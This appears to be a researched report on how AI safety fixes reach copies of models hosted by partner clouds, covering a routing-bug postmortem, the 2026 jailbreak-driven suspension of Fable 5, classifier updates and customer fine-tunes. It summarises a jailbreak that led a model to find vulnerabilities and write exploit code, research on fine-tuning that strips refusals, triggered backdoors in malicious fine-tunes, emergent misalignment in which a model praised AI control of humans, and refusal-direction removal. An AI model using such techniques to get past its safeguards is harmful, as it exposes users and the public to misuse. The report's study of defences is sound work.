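On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending some ordinary, shorter Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. Those servers answered them less well. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, reports that about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers caused many more to be misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next ones probably did too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

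The same bug appeared on all three platforms that served Claude, at very different rates:

| Platform | Misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests | State of the fix on 17 September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Complete by 16 September |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at its peak | Still rolling out |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | Complete by 16 September |

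According to Anthropic, the misrouting began on Bedrock on 12 August and on Vertex AI on 27 August. The faulty software may have taken one to three weeks to reach the partner clouds.

Anthropic first deployed the fix on 4 September. It gives a single completion date for its own platforms and Vertex AI, so the fix may have reached both equally fast. The Bedrock rollout had lasted 13 days when the postmortem came out, and the postmortem still describes it as under way, with no completion date.

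One reason for the slow rollout is that Claude runs on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own version of the serving software, and Anthropic wants equally good answers from all of them, so it has to check every change on every platform. The bug's low rate on Bedrock probably mattered too, because a bug that misroutes fewer than one request in 500 can wait for a scheduled release. A fix for a dangerous jailbreak presumably would not wait, so thirteen days is weak evidence of how fast AWS and Anthropic could move in an emergency.

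Finding the bug took longer than fixing it. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading the bad exchanges unless a user had reported them.

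Two other bugs in the same weeks never reached customers on the partner clouds, Bedrock and Vertex AI. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API, and Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September. Another update triggered a hidden fault in the software that prepares Claude to run on TPUs, so the model sometimes overlooked the most likely next word. Anthropic reversed that update for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. Separate installations slow repairs, but they can also keep a bad change away from a partner's customers until the developer has caught it.

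### The warning about Fable 5

The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a jailbreak. Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday, according to media reports collected in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

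The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. According to Axios, officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic. The accounts are partly compatible if the 90-minute deadline came at the end of those talks.

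Retraining a classifier takes far more than 90 minutes. Anthropic could probably have lowered its existing classifier's threshold on its own servers within 90 minutes, though this would have caused many more false alarms. But it would have needed AWS and Google to make the same change on their servers.

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Checking would have been even harder for people who used Claude through a reseller, because Anthropic often doesn't know their names.

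### Switching the models off

Anthropic posted the suspension on its status page at 8:50 pm, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 in Claude's app and in Claude Code at 9:01 pm. He then ran a script that sent "hi" to the API about once a minute. The 36th attempt got a reply shortly before 9:58, and the 37th failed at 9:59.

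For this one user, Anthropic took 4 hours and 38 minutes to carry out the order on its own API. Others may have lost access earlier or later. In the error message, Anthropic told callers to use Opus 4.8, but the API didn't switch them to it, so an application without its own backup stopped working.

On Bedrock, AWS had to revoke access itself. In a status notice posted at 9:26 pm and preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS wrote that Anthropic had asked it to do so "for all users in all regions". Nobody seems to have published a test like Willison's for Bedrock, so the exact cut-off time there is unknown. But AWS announced the removal before Willison lost access to Anthropic's own API, which suggests that asking another company added little delay that night. Withdrawing a model is easier than updating one because the partner has nothing to build or install.

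The other clouds left less of a record. Google would have had to remove the models from the Claude service it runs, while Anthropic could remove them from Microsoft Foundry itself. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Fable 5's launch on 9 June but do not mention its suspension or return in any entry from then through the end of August. GitHub (2026) announced on 12 June that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but did not give the time.

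Resellers didn't have to switch anything off. Netlify, a web-hosting company, sells access to Claude through a gateway that forwards requests. At 4:25 am on Saturday, it reported that requests for Fable 5 were failing because Anthropic had suspended the model, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved on Monday 15 June, although Fable 5 didn't come back until more than two weeks later.

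### Anthropic's objection and the new classifier

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said every safeguard in the industry has some such gap, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

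Anthropic's later tests support part of this. The company reported that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Amazon's results therefore gave an attacker little that other products didn't already offer.

But officials may have been more worried about what else the technique could extract. Anthropic concluded that it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and that it only got past the blocks on probably harmless requests, which are refused as a safety margin. The government never published its own evidence, so this is hard for outsiders to check. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could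 not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

Anthropic fixed the flaw anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Attackers might succeed more often with a modified technique, and Anthropic published no figure for modified versions.

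### Switching them back on

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to its own services on 1 July and to AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible".

Bedrock restored access very quickly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that an engineer at the Japanese IT company got an answer from Fable 5 at 2:50 am Eastern time on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported at 12:20 pm that Anthropic had restored global access. Anthropic hasn't published the hour its own API resumed, so the Bedrock copy may have come back first.

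Fable 5 came back unevenly, though, and a customer's access on 1 July depended on which profile or endpoint their software used. Classmethod now found the model listed in five Regions (Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo), up from two at launch. Requests through a profile that spreads work over the three American Regions succeeded, but requests through the worldwide profile failed from both Virginia and Tokyo. Requests to Mantle, Bedrock's newer endpoint, failed in all five Regions with an error that the model did not exist, although AWS had offered Fable 5 on Mantle at launch.

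Classmethod asked Fable 5 only to confirm its name, which doesn't show whether the new classifier was running. It very likely was, because the government had lifted the controls after Anthropic added the classifier, and AWS would have had little reason to restore the model without it. The same day, Zheng (2026) told Vercel's customers in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that the model was the one they had used from 9 to 12 June, with only the classifiers changed.

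GitHub also re-enabled Fable 5 in Copilot on 1 July. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* is the best available account for Google Cloud and Foundry, and it says all three partner clouds followed "soon after" Anthropic's own services. Fable 5 was still missing from Foundry when Microsoft made its Claude service generally available on 29 June, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

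The model was off for 18 days before its fast return to Bedrock, and AWS could have installed and tested the new safeguards at any point after Anthropic finished them. When the government gave permission, AWS may only have had to make the model available again. The fast return therefore doesn't show that AWS can install a classifier overnight. A partner updating the classifier on a model already in service doesn't get this hidden preparation time.

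### The biology classifier of August 2026

Such an update followed in August. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. This also blocked people who asked what their blood test meant. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses it allowed in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and drug design stayed blocked.

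The new version went live on Claude's apps and Anthropic's own API on 6 August. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives that date and lists Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as "to follow".

Anthropic has published no date for any of the four routes. The help article still lists them as "to follow", although Anthropic has since extended it to cover Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Google Cloud's release notes for August don't mention the change either. Most likely the clouds received the new classifier at some point and Anthropic never updated the article to say so. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 arrived on the partner clouds after August, and Anthropic is unlikely to have shipped them with a classifier it had already replaced. This doesn't establish whether customers who stayed on Fable 5 received the new one.

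The delay is surprising on two of the four late routes, Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Foundry, because Anthropic operates them itself and didn't need another company to install anything. It may have wanted to watch the new classifier on its own services first, or those two routes may follow a separate release schedule. A copy in a partner's cloud can therefore miss the first day of a fix even when the model's developer operates it.

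This update loosened a safeguard, so the delay was inconvenient rather than dangerous. A nurse who asked about a lab result in Claude's app on 7 August would probably have got Fable 5's answer. If her hospital used a tool built on Bedrock, the old classifier might have blocked the same question. Anthropic would have more reason to hurry with a classifier that closed a serious gap, but the release would still have to go through the same partners.

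### Installing, deciding and consenting

The first two incidents can be split into intervals according to what took the time:

| Interval | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Routing bug begins to first deployment of the fix | 30 days | Finding the fault |
| First deployment to completion on Vertex AI | Up to 12 days | Installing software |
| First deployment to completion on Bedrock | At least 13 days | Installing software |
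| Amazon's warning to the US directive | About a day | Deciding |
| Directive to the cut-off Willison measured | 4 hours 38 minutes | Switching off |
| Suspension to the end of the controls | 18 days | Negotiating and retraining the classifier |
| End of the controls to Fable 5 answering on Bedrock | Under 27 hours | Switching on |

Anthropic hasn't disclosed when it finished the classifier, so it is unclear for how many of the 18 days the fix was ready while the talks continued.

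Anthropic wants to shorten such arguments, so it is drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on at least the first. Officials might still have disagreed, but the dispute would have been about a specific score.

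For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The June proposal contains no deadline for deploying those measures on partner clouds, even though the three largest partners are helping to write it. A deadline would probably help Bedrock's customers more than a faster severity score.

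Customers can also cause delays. In Copilot, an administrator at each company has to turn on Fable 5, and by doing so acknowledges the 30-day retention rule. Google Cloud and Bedrock also required customers to accept data terms first. Such a step may have caused one of Classmethod's errors on 1 July. Its request from Tokyo failed because the data retention mode there was still "default", which doesn't work with Fable 5. The engineer had set up retention before the suspension, but Bedrock keeps a separate setting for each Region, so the Tokyo setting probably hadn't been changed.

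These steps delay access to the model but don't delay fixes. A company that hasn't accepted the terms can't use Fable 5, so it isn't exposed to the model's flaws. Once it has accepted, AWS or Google can install a new classifier without asking again.

### Adding up the exposure

A simple sum shows how much a slow route matters. For each route, multiply its share of the model's traffic by the number of days before the fix arrives there, then add the results:

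E = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Here s is a route's share and d is its delay in days. E is measured in days of full traffic, so if E is 4, the number of unprotected requests equals the number the whole service handles in four days.

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that works on every copy and has a tested classifier ready on day zero. All the shares and delays below are invented:

| Route | Share of traffic | Delay in days | Share × delay |
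|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own apps and API | 60% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Developer-operated copies in partner clouds | 10% | 3 | 0.30 |
| Copies run by Google | 10% | 10 | 1.00 |
| Copies run by AWS | 20% | 14 | 2.80 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.25 |

At ten million requests a day, 42.5 million requests would go through without the new classifier. If one in 100,000 used the jailbreak, that would be 425 attempts. AWS carries a fifth of the traffic in this example but accounts for about two-thirds of the exposure. Halving AWS's delay would reduce E by 1.4, or a third, while updating the developer's own service instantly would reduce it by only 0.15.

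Finding the flaw sooner can help more than either. If the jailbreak had circulated for 30 days before the fix was ready, the same length of time the routing bug lasted, every route would have 30 extra days and E would be 34.25. Halving the delay at AWS would then reduce E by only about 4%.

The sum also assumes that the flaw is equally common everywhere. But the peak share of requests misrouted by the routing bug was about 89 times as high on Anthropic's own platforms as on Bedrock, so even a long delay on Bedrock did comparatively little harm. When a flaw's frequency differs between routes like this, each route's term needs a third factor, the share of requests in which the flaw appears.

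For jailbreaks the correction goes the other way and raises the sum, because attackers can switch routes. Suppose attackers are spread over the four routes like everyone else, and half of those on the developer's own service switch to Bedrock when the new classifier stops them after six hours. That moves 30% of all attempts to Bedrock for the remaining 13.75 days and adds about 4.1 days to the sum, nearly doubling it to 8.4. If every attacker could find the slowest route immediately, the exposure would be the full 14 days, however small that route's share of ordinary traffic.

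A developer that can't wait for its partners can ask them to withdraw the model until they have installed the fix. If they withdrew it in about five hours, roughly as long as Anthropic took on its own API in June, E would drop from 4.25 to 0.23, provided attackers stayed where they were. The remaining 4.02 would become lost service for the partners' customers. The actual suspension in June caused far more lost service, removing Fable 5 from every route for 18 days. Most of those days came after Anthropic had seen what it believed to be the report behind the order.

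## Customer fine-tunes

On the routes described so far, every customer uses the developer's own weights, so a fix works for any customer it reaches. A fine-tune has different weights. Suppose the law firm wants lease summaries in its house style. It gives Microsoft a few hundred leases with summaries its lawyers wrote, and Microsoft trains GPT-4.1 further on them and serves the resulting model only to the firm. If OpenAI then trained a flaw out of GPT-4.1, the firm's model would still have it.

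### How a host makes a fine-tune

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each customer ends up with a second model as large as the first. Google Cloud notes that this takes much more computing power to train and serve. Hosts therefore often train an adapter instead. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that Azure uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

A language model's layers consist mostly of large grids of weights, called matrices. The method in *LoRA* (2021) leaves each original matrix, W₀, as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) writes the matrix that the layer then uses as

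W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Matrix A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and matrix B expands them back to full width. The rank, r, is small, and α is a fixed number that scales the correction.

Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adjusts 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Google Cloud allowed adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for its Gemini 2.5 models. These sizes are probably values of r.

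The host can keep the adapter in a separate file, or add it once to the base weights W₀ and serve the merged matrix. Merging does not slow the model's answers. On Bedrock, AWS stores the finished model and gives the customer an ID to call it. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the tuned model appears in the customer's own project with its own endpoint, but Google still runs it.

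### Why retraining the base model doesn't repair the fine-tune

Suppose one weight in GPT-4.1 is 2.0, and the firm's training adds 0.5 because 2.5 works best for leases. OpenAI then retrains GPT-4.1 to remove a flaw, and the weight becomes 2.4. The firm's fine-tune still uses 2.0 + 0.5. If someone put the old adapter on the new base, the weight would be 2.9. The combination might work well, but neither OpenAI nor the firm has tested it.

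In a real model, the mismatch can build up from layer to layer. Each layer's adapter was trained on the outputs of the old layers before it, but the new layers produce different outputs. If the new model's matrices have different dimensions, the adapter doesn't fit.

Hosts tie each fine-tune to one dated version of its base. On Azure, the fine-tune's name begins with that version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. To get OpenAI's repair, the firm has to retrain on the new base and test the result. Microsoft says training takes minutes to hours, but the firm's lawyers would probably need longer to check the new summaries. If the firm has lost its training examples, it can't retrain at all. OpenAI and Microsoft also let customers fine-tune an existing fine-tune, so a firm that has improved its model in three rounds may have to repeat all three.

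### Measures that still work

Microsoft can filter and limit traffic to the firm's model just as it does for the base model, but OpenAI's own fixes mostly don't reach it:

| Measure | Does it affect the firm's fine-tune on Azure? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft improves its filters | Yes, unless the firm has turned them off |
| Microsoft cuts the firm's rate limit or suspends the firm | Yes |
| OpenAI tightens its own classifiers | Only if Microsoft makes a similar change |
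| OpenAI edits ChatGPT's system prompt | No |
| OpenAI retrains GPT-4.1 | Not until the firm trains on the new version |

The firm can add a warning to its own system prompt, but this is riskier with a fine-tuned model than with an ordinary one. Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message that they used in training, because the model might not perform as expected with a different one. A warning that worked well on GPT-4.1 might therefore make the firm's summaries worse, or do less to correct the flaw.

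A filter that reads only text needs no adjustment for a fine-tune. But a probe reads the model's activations, which fine-tuning changes, so the host should test the base model's probe on a fine-tune before relying on it there.

### What customers can fine-tune

These were the arrangements according to the hosts' documents from May to November 2026:

| Host | Models open to fine-tuning | Fine-tunes when the base model retires |
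|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models, for existing customers only | Stop on the same day |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, o4-mini, GPT-5 (private preview), four models with published weights | Run for another year, for OpenAI's models |
| AWS | Amazon's own Nova and Titan models | Customers should move before the base model goes |
| Google | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash | Have ended with the base model |

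OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, those that hadn't used a fine-tune in the previous 60 days. The rest can create new fine-tunes until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and its fine-tunes shut down on 14 January, so a GPT-4.1 fine-tune made on the last day would work for about a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but by then customers won't be able to fine-tune it themselves.

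This strict schedule removes old flaws. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model but reserves the right to retire one sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Withdrawing a base model in an emergency would presumably withdraw its fine-tunes too.

Microsoft keeps fine-tunes running for much longer than OpenAI does. Under its schedule published by June 2026, ordinary GPT-4.1 was due to leave Azure on 14 October 2026, but fine-tunes of it could run until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's own fine-tunes were due to stop. Existing customers could keep training new ones until at least April 2027. Microsoft presents the longer life as a selling point. In February, it advertised that it would soon be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and gave 31 March 2027 as the last day for running those fine-tunes. By June, it had moved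 the date to 1 October.

Customers will thus be using and even creating variants of a model that its developer has retired. If someone finds a new flaw in GPT-4.1 in mid-2027, OpenAI will have little reason to train a repaired version, and Microsoft will have to rely mostly on its filters. Customers can also redeploy an unused fine-tune at any time, because Azure deletes its deployment after 15 days without requests but keeps the model.

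In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, and several of Meta's Llama models. AWS doesn't allow new fine-tuning jobs on a model once it has scheduled the model for removal. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, by late November that rule excluded all the Llama models on the July list, and AWS had removed Claude 3 Haiku from the only Region where customers could fine-tune it. Therefore, there are probably no customer fine-tunes of Fable or Opus on Bedrock that a repair could miss.

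During the notice period, Bedrock customers can still use an existing fine-tune and create new deployments of it. AWS's *Model lifecycle* applies the same rules to models launched since 7 September. AWS urges customers to finish migrating before the base model's end date, but doesn't explicitly say that fine-tunes stop working then.

Google offers fine-tuning on more recent models. Its guide uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example, and Google Cloud has added reserved capacity for serving fine-tuned Gemini 3 models. When Google retired Gemini 1.0 Pro in April 2025, it told customers that the retirement included "all fine-tuned versions", according to an email reproduced in *Vertex*, a post on Google Cloud's community forum. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, Cristobal reported that a fine-tune was due to expire on the same day as its base model and asked whether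 it would really stop working. The reply recommended keeping up with the documentation.

A shutdown deadline forces customers to change models, but there may be no suitable replacement. In April 2026, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* described a live service running on fine-tunes of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was due to shut that model down on 17 June and did not yet allow fine-tuning on any Gemini 3 model. By May, Google Cloud had postponed the shutdown to 16 October at the earliest. A developer that wants customers to leave a flawed base model quickly needs to offer a repaired one that they can fine-tune.

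### Checks before and after training

OpenAI and Microsoft both test a finished fine-tune before the customer can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 test categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many test answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the fine-tune and tells the customer which category failed.

Microsoft also screens the training examples. According to a March 2025 edition of its guide, a fine-tuning job fails if the examples contain harmful content above a set severity. The customer gets a list of the categories of harmful content and isn't charged for the failed job.

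These checks run around the time of training, and neither company's guide describes repeating them when someone discovers a new flaw. An attacker may also get past them. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that harmful training data can look completely innocuous. The resulting model can behave well in tests and reveal a dangerous ability only when a request contains a trigger known to the attacker. Filters on live traffic then have to catch what the earlier checks missed.

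Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests even when the customer is honest and the training examples contain nothing for a data filter to find.

### How training weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Stanford, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and broke its safeguards, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024). The fine-tuned model complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including for malware and hate speech. Fine-tuning on commonly used harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, but less.

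Recent experiments on other models show the same weakness, though GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model and hosts have since added checks. *RefusalGuard* (2026) used LoRA to train small models with published weights on harmful examples. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then succeeded 72% to 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A larger Qwen model lost its refusals in much the same way, so size alone gave little protection.

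A host's data filter might have caught those examples. It would have had less reason to stop the training sets in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which were all harmless. The study fine-tuned seven chat models, three times each per dataset, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Three datasets of general instructions and answers did the most damage:

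| Training data | LoRA fine-tunes with weakened refusals | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

Training on narrow tasks mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. A firm that trains a model only to summarise leases is therefore probably safer than one that trains a general assistant, but it can't be sure of that.

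Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did, leaving models that complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Hosts therefore have a reason besides cost to prefer adapters.

These results also apply to a customer who retrains on a repaired base. Suppose the old base answered 15% of a certain kind of harmful request, and the developer's repair cuts this to 5%. If the customer's training adds 22 percentage points, the new fine-tune answers 27%, which is better than the 37% it would have answered on the old base but worse than the old base's 15%. Real effects may not simply add. The customer still has to test the retrained fine-tune, because the developer's measurements on the base model don't apply to it.

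Repeating the same training can give a different safety result. In the 2026 study, harmful-compliance rates differed by a median of 5 points, and by up to 26, between runs that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found variation among five models trained on Alpaca in similar ways. So a good safety result for the firm's old fine-tune is weak evidence about its replacement.

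The 2025 study also found that fine-tuning made some of GPT-4o mini's answers more toxic, which a count of refusals would not show. The fine-tuned versions still refused more often than the models with published weights in the same test. After training on Dolly, a harmless dataset, the model produced a threat to kill someone for voting. The original model produced nothing like this in the study.

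Fine-tuning can also make a model give misaligned answers to harmless questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a narrow coding task in which the example answers contained security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI control of humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. They called this emergent misalignment. A filter that looks for requests about weapons or hacking could easily miss such answers, because the questions were harmless.

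### Carrying a repair to the fine-tunes

Asking every customer to train again is slow, so researchers have looked for repairs that someone could make once and add to many fine-tunes. The simplest uses the difference between two sets of weights. If OpenAI's repair changes a matrix in GPT-4.1 from W₀ to W₀ + D, Microsoft could in principle add D to the firm's fine-tune:

W = W₀ + D + (α/r)BA

This is the same sum as putting the old adapter on the new base, so it carries the same risk. D and the adapter each came from training without the other, so they may interfere. D may also include changes unrelated to the flaw.

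Adding weight differences has worked fairly well in experiments. In 2024, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA, which takes the difference in weights between a safe model and a deliberately unsafe version of it, and adds that difference to fine-tunes that have become less safe. Harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models trained with adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models, and the models kept most of their skill at the customer's task. However, RESTA restored safety that fine-tuning had damaged, and a repair for a newly discovered flaw might transfer less well.

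Other methods specifically target refusals. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a chat model's refusals depend heavily on one direction in its activations, a pattern across thousands of values. When they edited the weights to remove that direction, the model largely stopped refusing. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reverses the edit by writing the base model's refusal direction into the fine-tune's weights.

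*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) packages a similar edit as a patch for a whole family of fine-tunes. It estimates the direction by comparing the base model's activations on contrasting prompts, and stores the change as a rank-1 adapter. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix above, the adapter contains only 8,192 numbers. A developer could send a host one small file per base model, and the host could add it to each fine-tune without using the customer's training data.

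Some evidence suggests this could work. In the seven chat models with weakened refusals, a simple linear calculation on the activations could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened that signal less than its link to refusal, so a patch may only need to strengthen the link. But treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification, since *Safety Direction Adapter* cites later work suggesting that refusals involve several.

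The patch also has to be strong enough for fine-tunes that the developer has never tested. Suppose a base model needs 2 more units of push towards refusal, and the developer makes a patch that adds 3. If a customer's training has pushed the model 2 units further from refusal, the fine-tune needs 4 and the patch is too weak. A patch that adds 6 would be enough, but it might make other customers' models refuse ordinary work.

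*TRACE* (2026) tries to prepare for this by training the patch against simulated customer fine-tunes. In each round, it switches the patch off and fine-tunes the model on one batch of harmful examples and one batch from an ordinary task. It then trains the patch to restore refusals on the altered model without hurting its performance on the ordinary task. By the end, the patch has been trained against many stages of damage. The study aims to show that learning a reusable patch is practical, and doesn't claim to have found the best one. A real customer's data could still change a model in ways the simulation didn't cover.

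*HyperSafe* (2026) attaches a small separate network to the fine-tune that gives each prompt a safety score. It does this without changing the fine-tune's weights, which avoids much of the risk to the customer's task. It works much like an input classifier, but each fine-tune needs its own version, so a host with thousands of customers would have to set up thousands. *RefusalGuard* instead changes the training process so that refusals survive better. A host could build that into its service, but it would protect only fine-tunes made afterwards.

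Most of this work concerns refusals, so a patch might help a fine-tune that has started answering questions about weapons, but there is little reason to think it would fix flattery or faulty code. The hosts' guides to fine-tuning describe no such patches, and a host that adopted one would have to decide how to test it. Microsoft could measure whether the patched model refused harmful requests, but only the firm's lawyers could judge whether it still summarised leases properly. Microsoft would have to either patch every customer's model before the customers had checked the result or wait for each customer to check. In an emergency it would do better to tighten its filters first and keep them tight while customers test the patch.

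## Isolated networks and downloaded weights

Microsoft can patch a fine-tuned model that it hosts. But a developer has no connection to a copy on a classified military network, and may not know about a copy that someone has downloaded.

### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has used versions known as Claude Gov since March 2025.

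In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from the Pentagon's national-security systems.

Much of the argument that followed was about whether Anthropic could interfere with a copy it had already delivered. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote in a memo of 2 March that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, denied this in a court filing later that month. According to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), he wrote that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" and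 that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to modify the model. Anthropic told an appeals court the same thing in April, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*.

The government has since given up most of its original claim. On 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model or see the Pentagon's prompts.

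Testing can't fully rule out a poisoned version, because it could contain a hidden trigger, as a malicious fine-tune could. But the court saw no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. It also noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. The California court struck down one designation on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered the kill-switch argument by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped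 in amber". The majority also cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deception and subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract terms.

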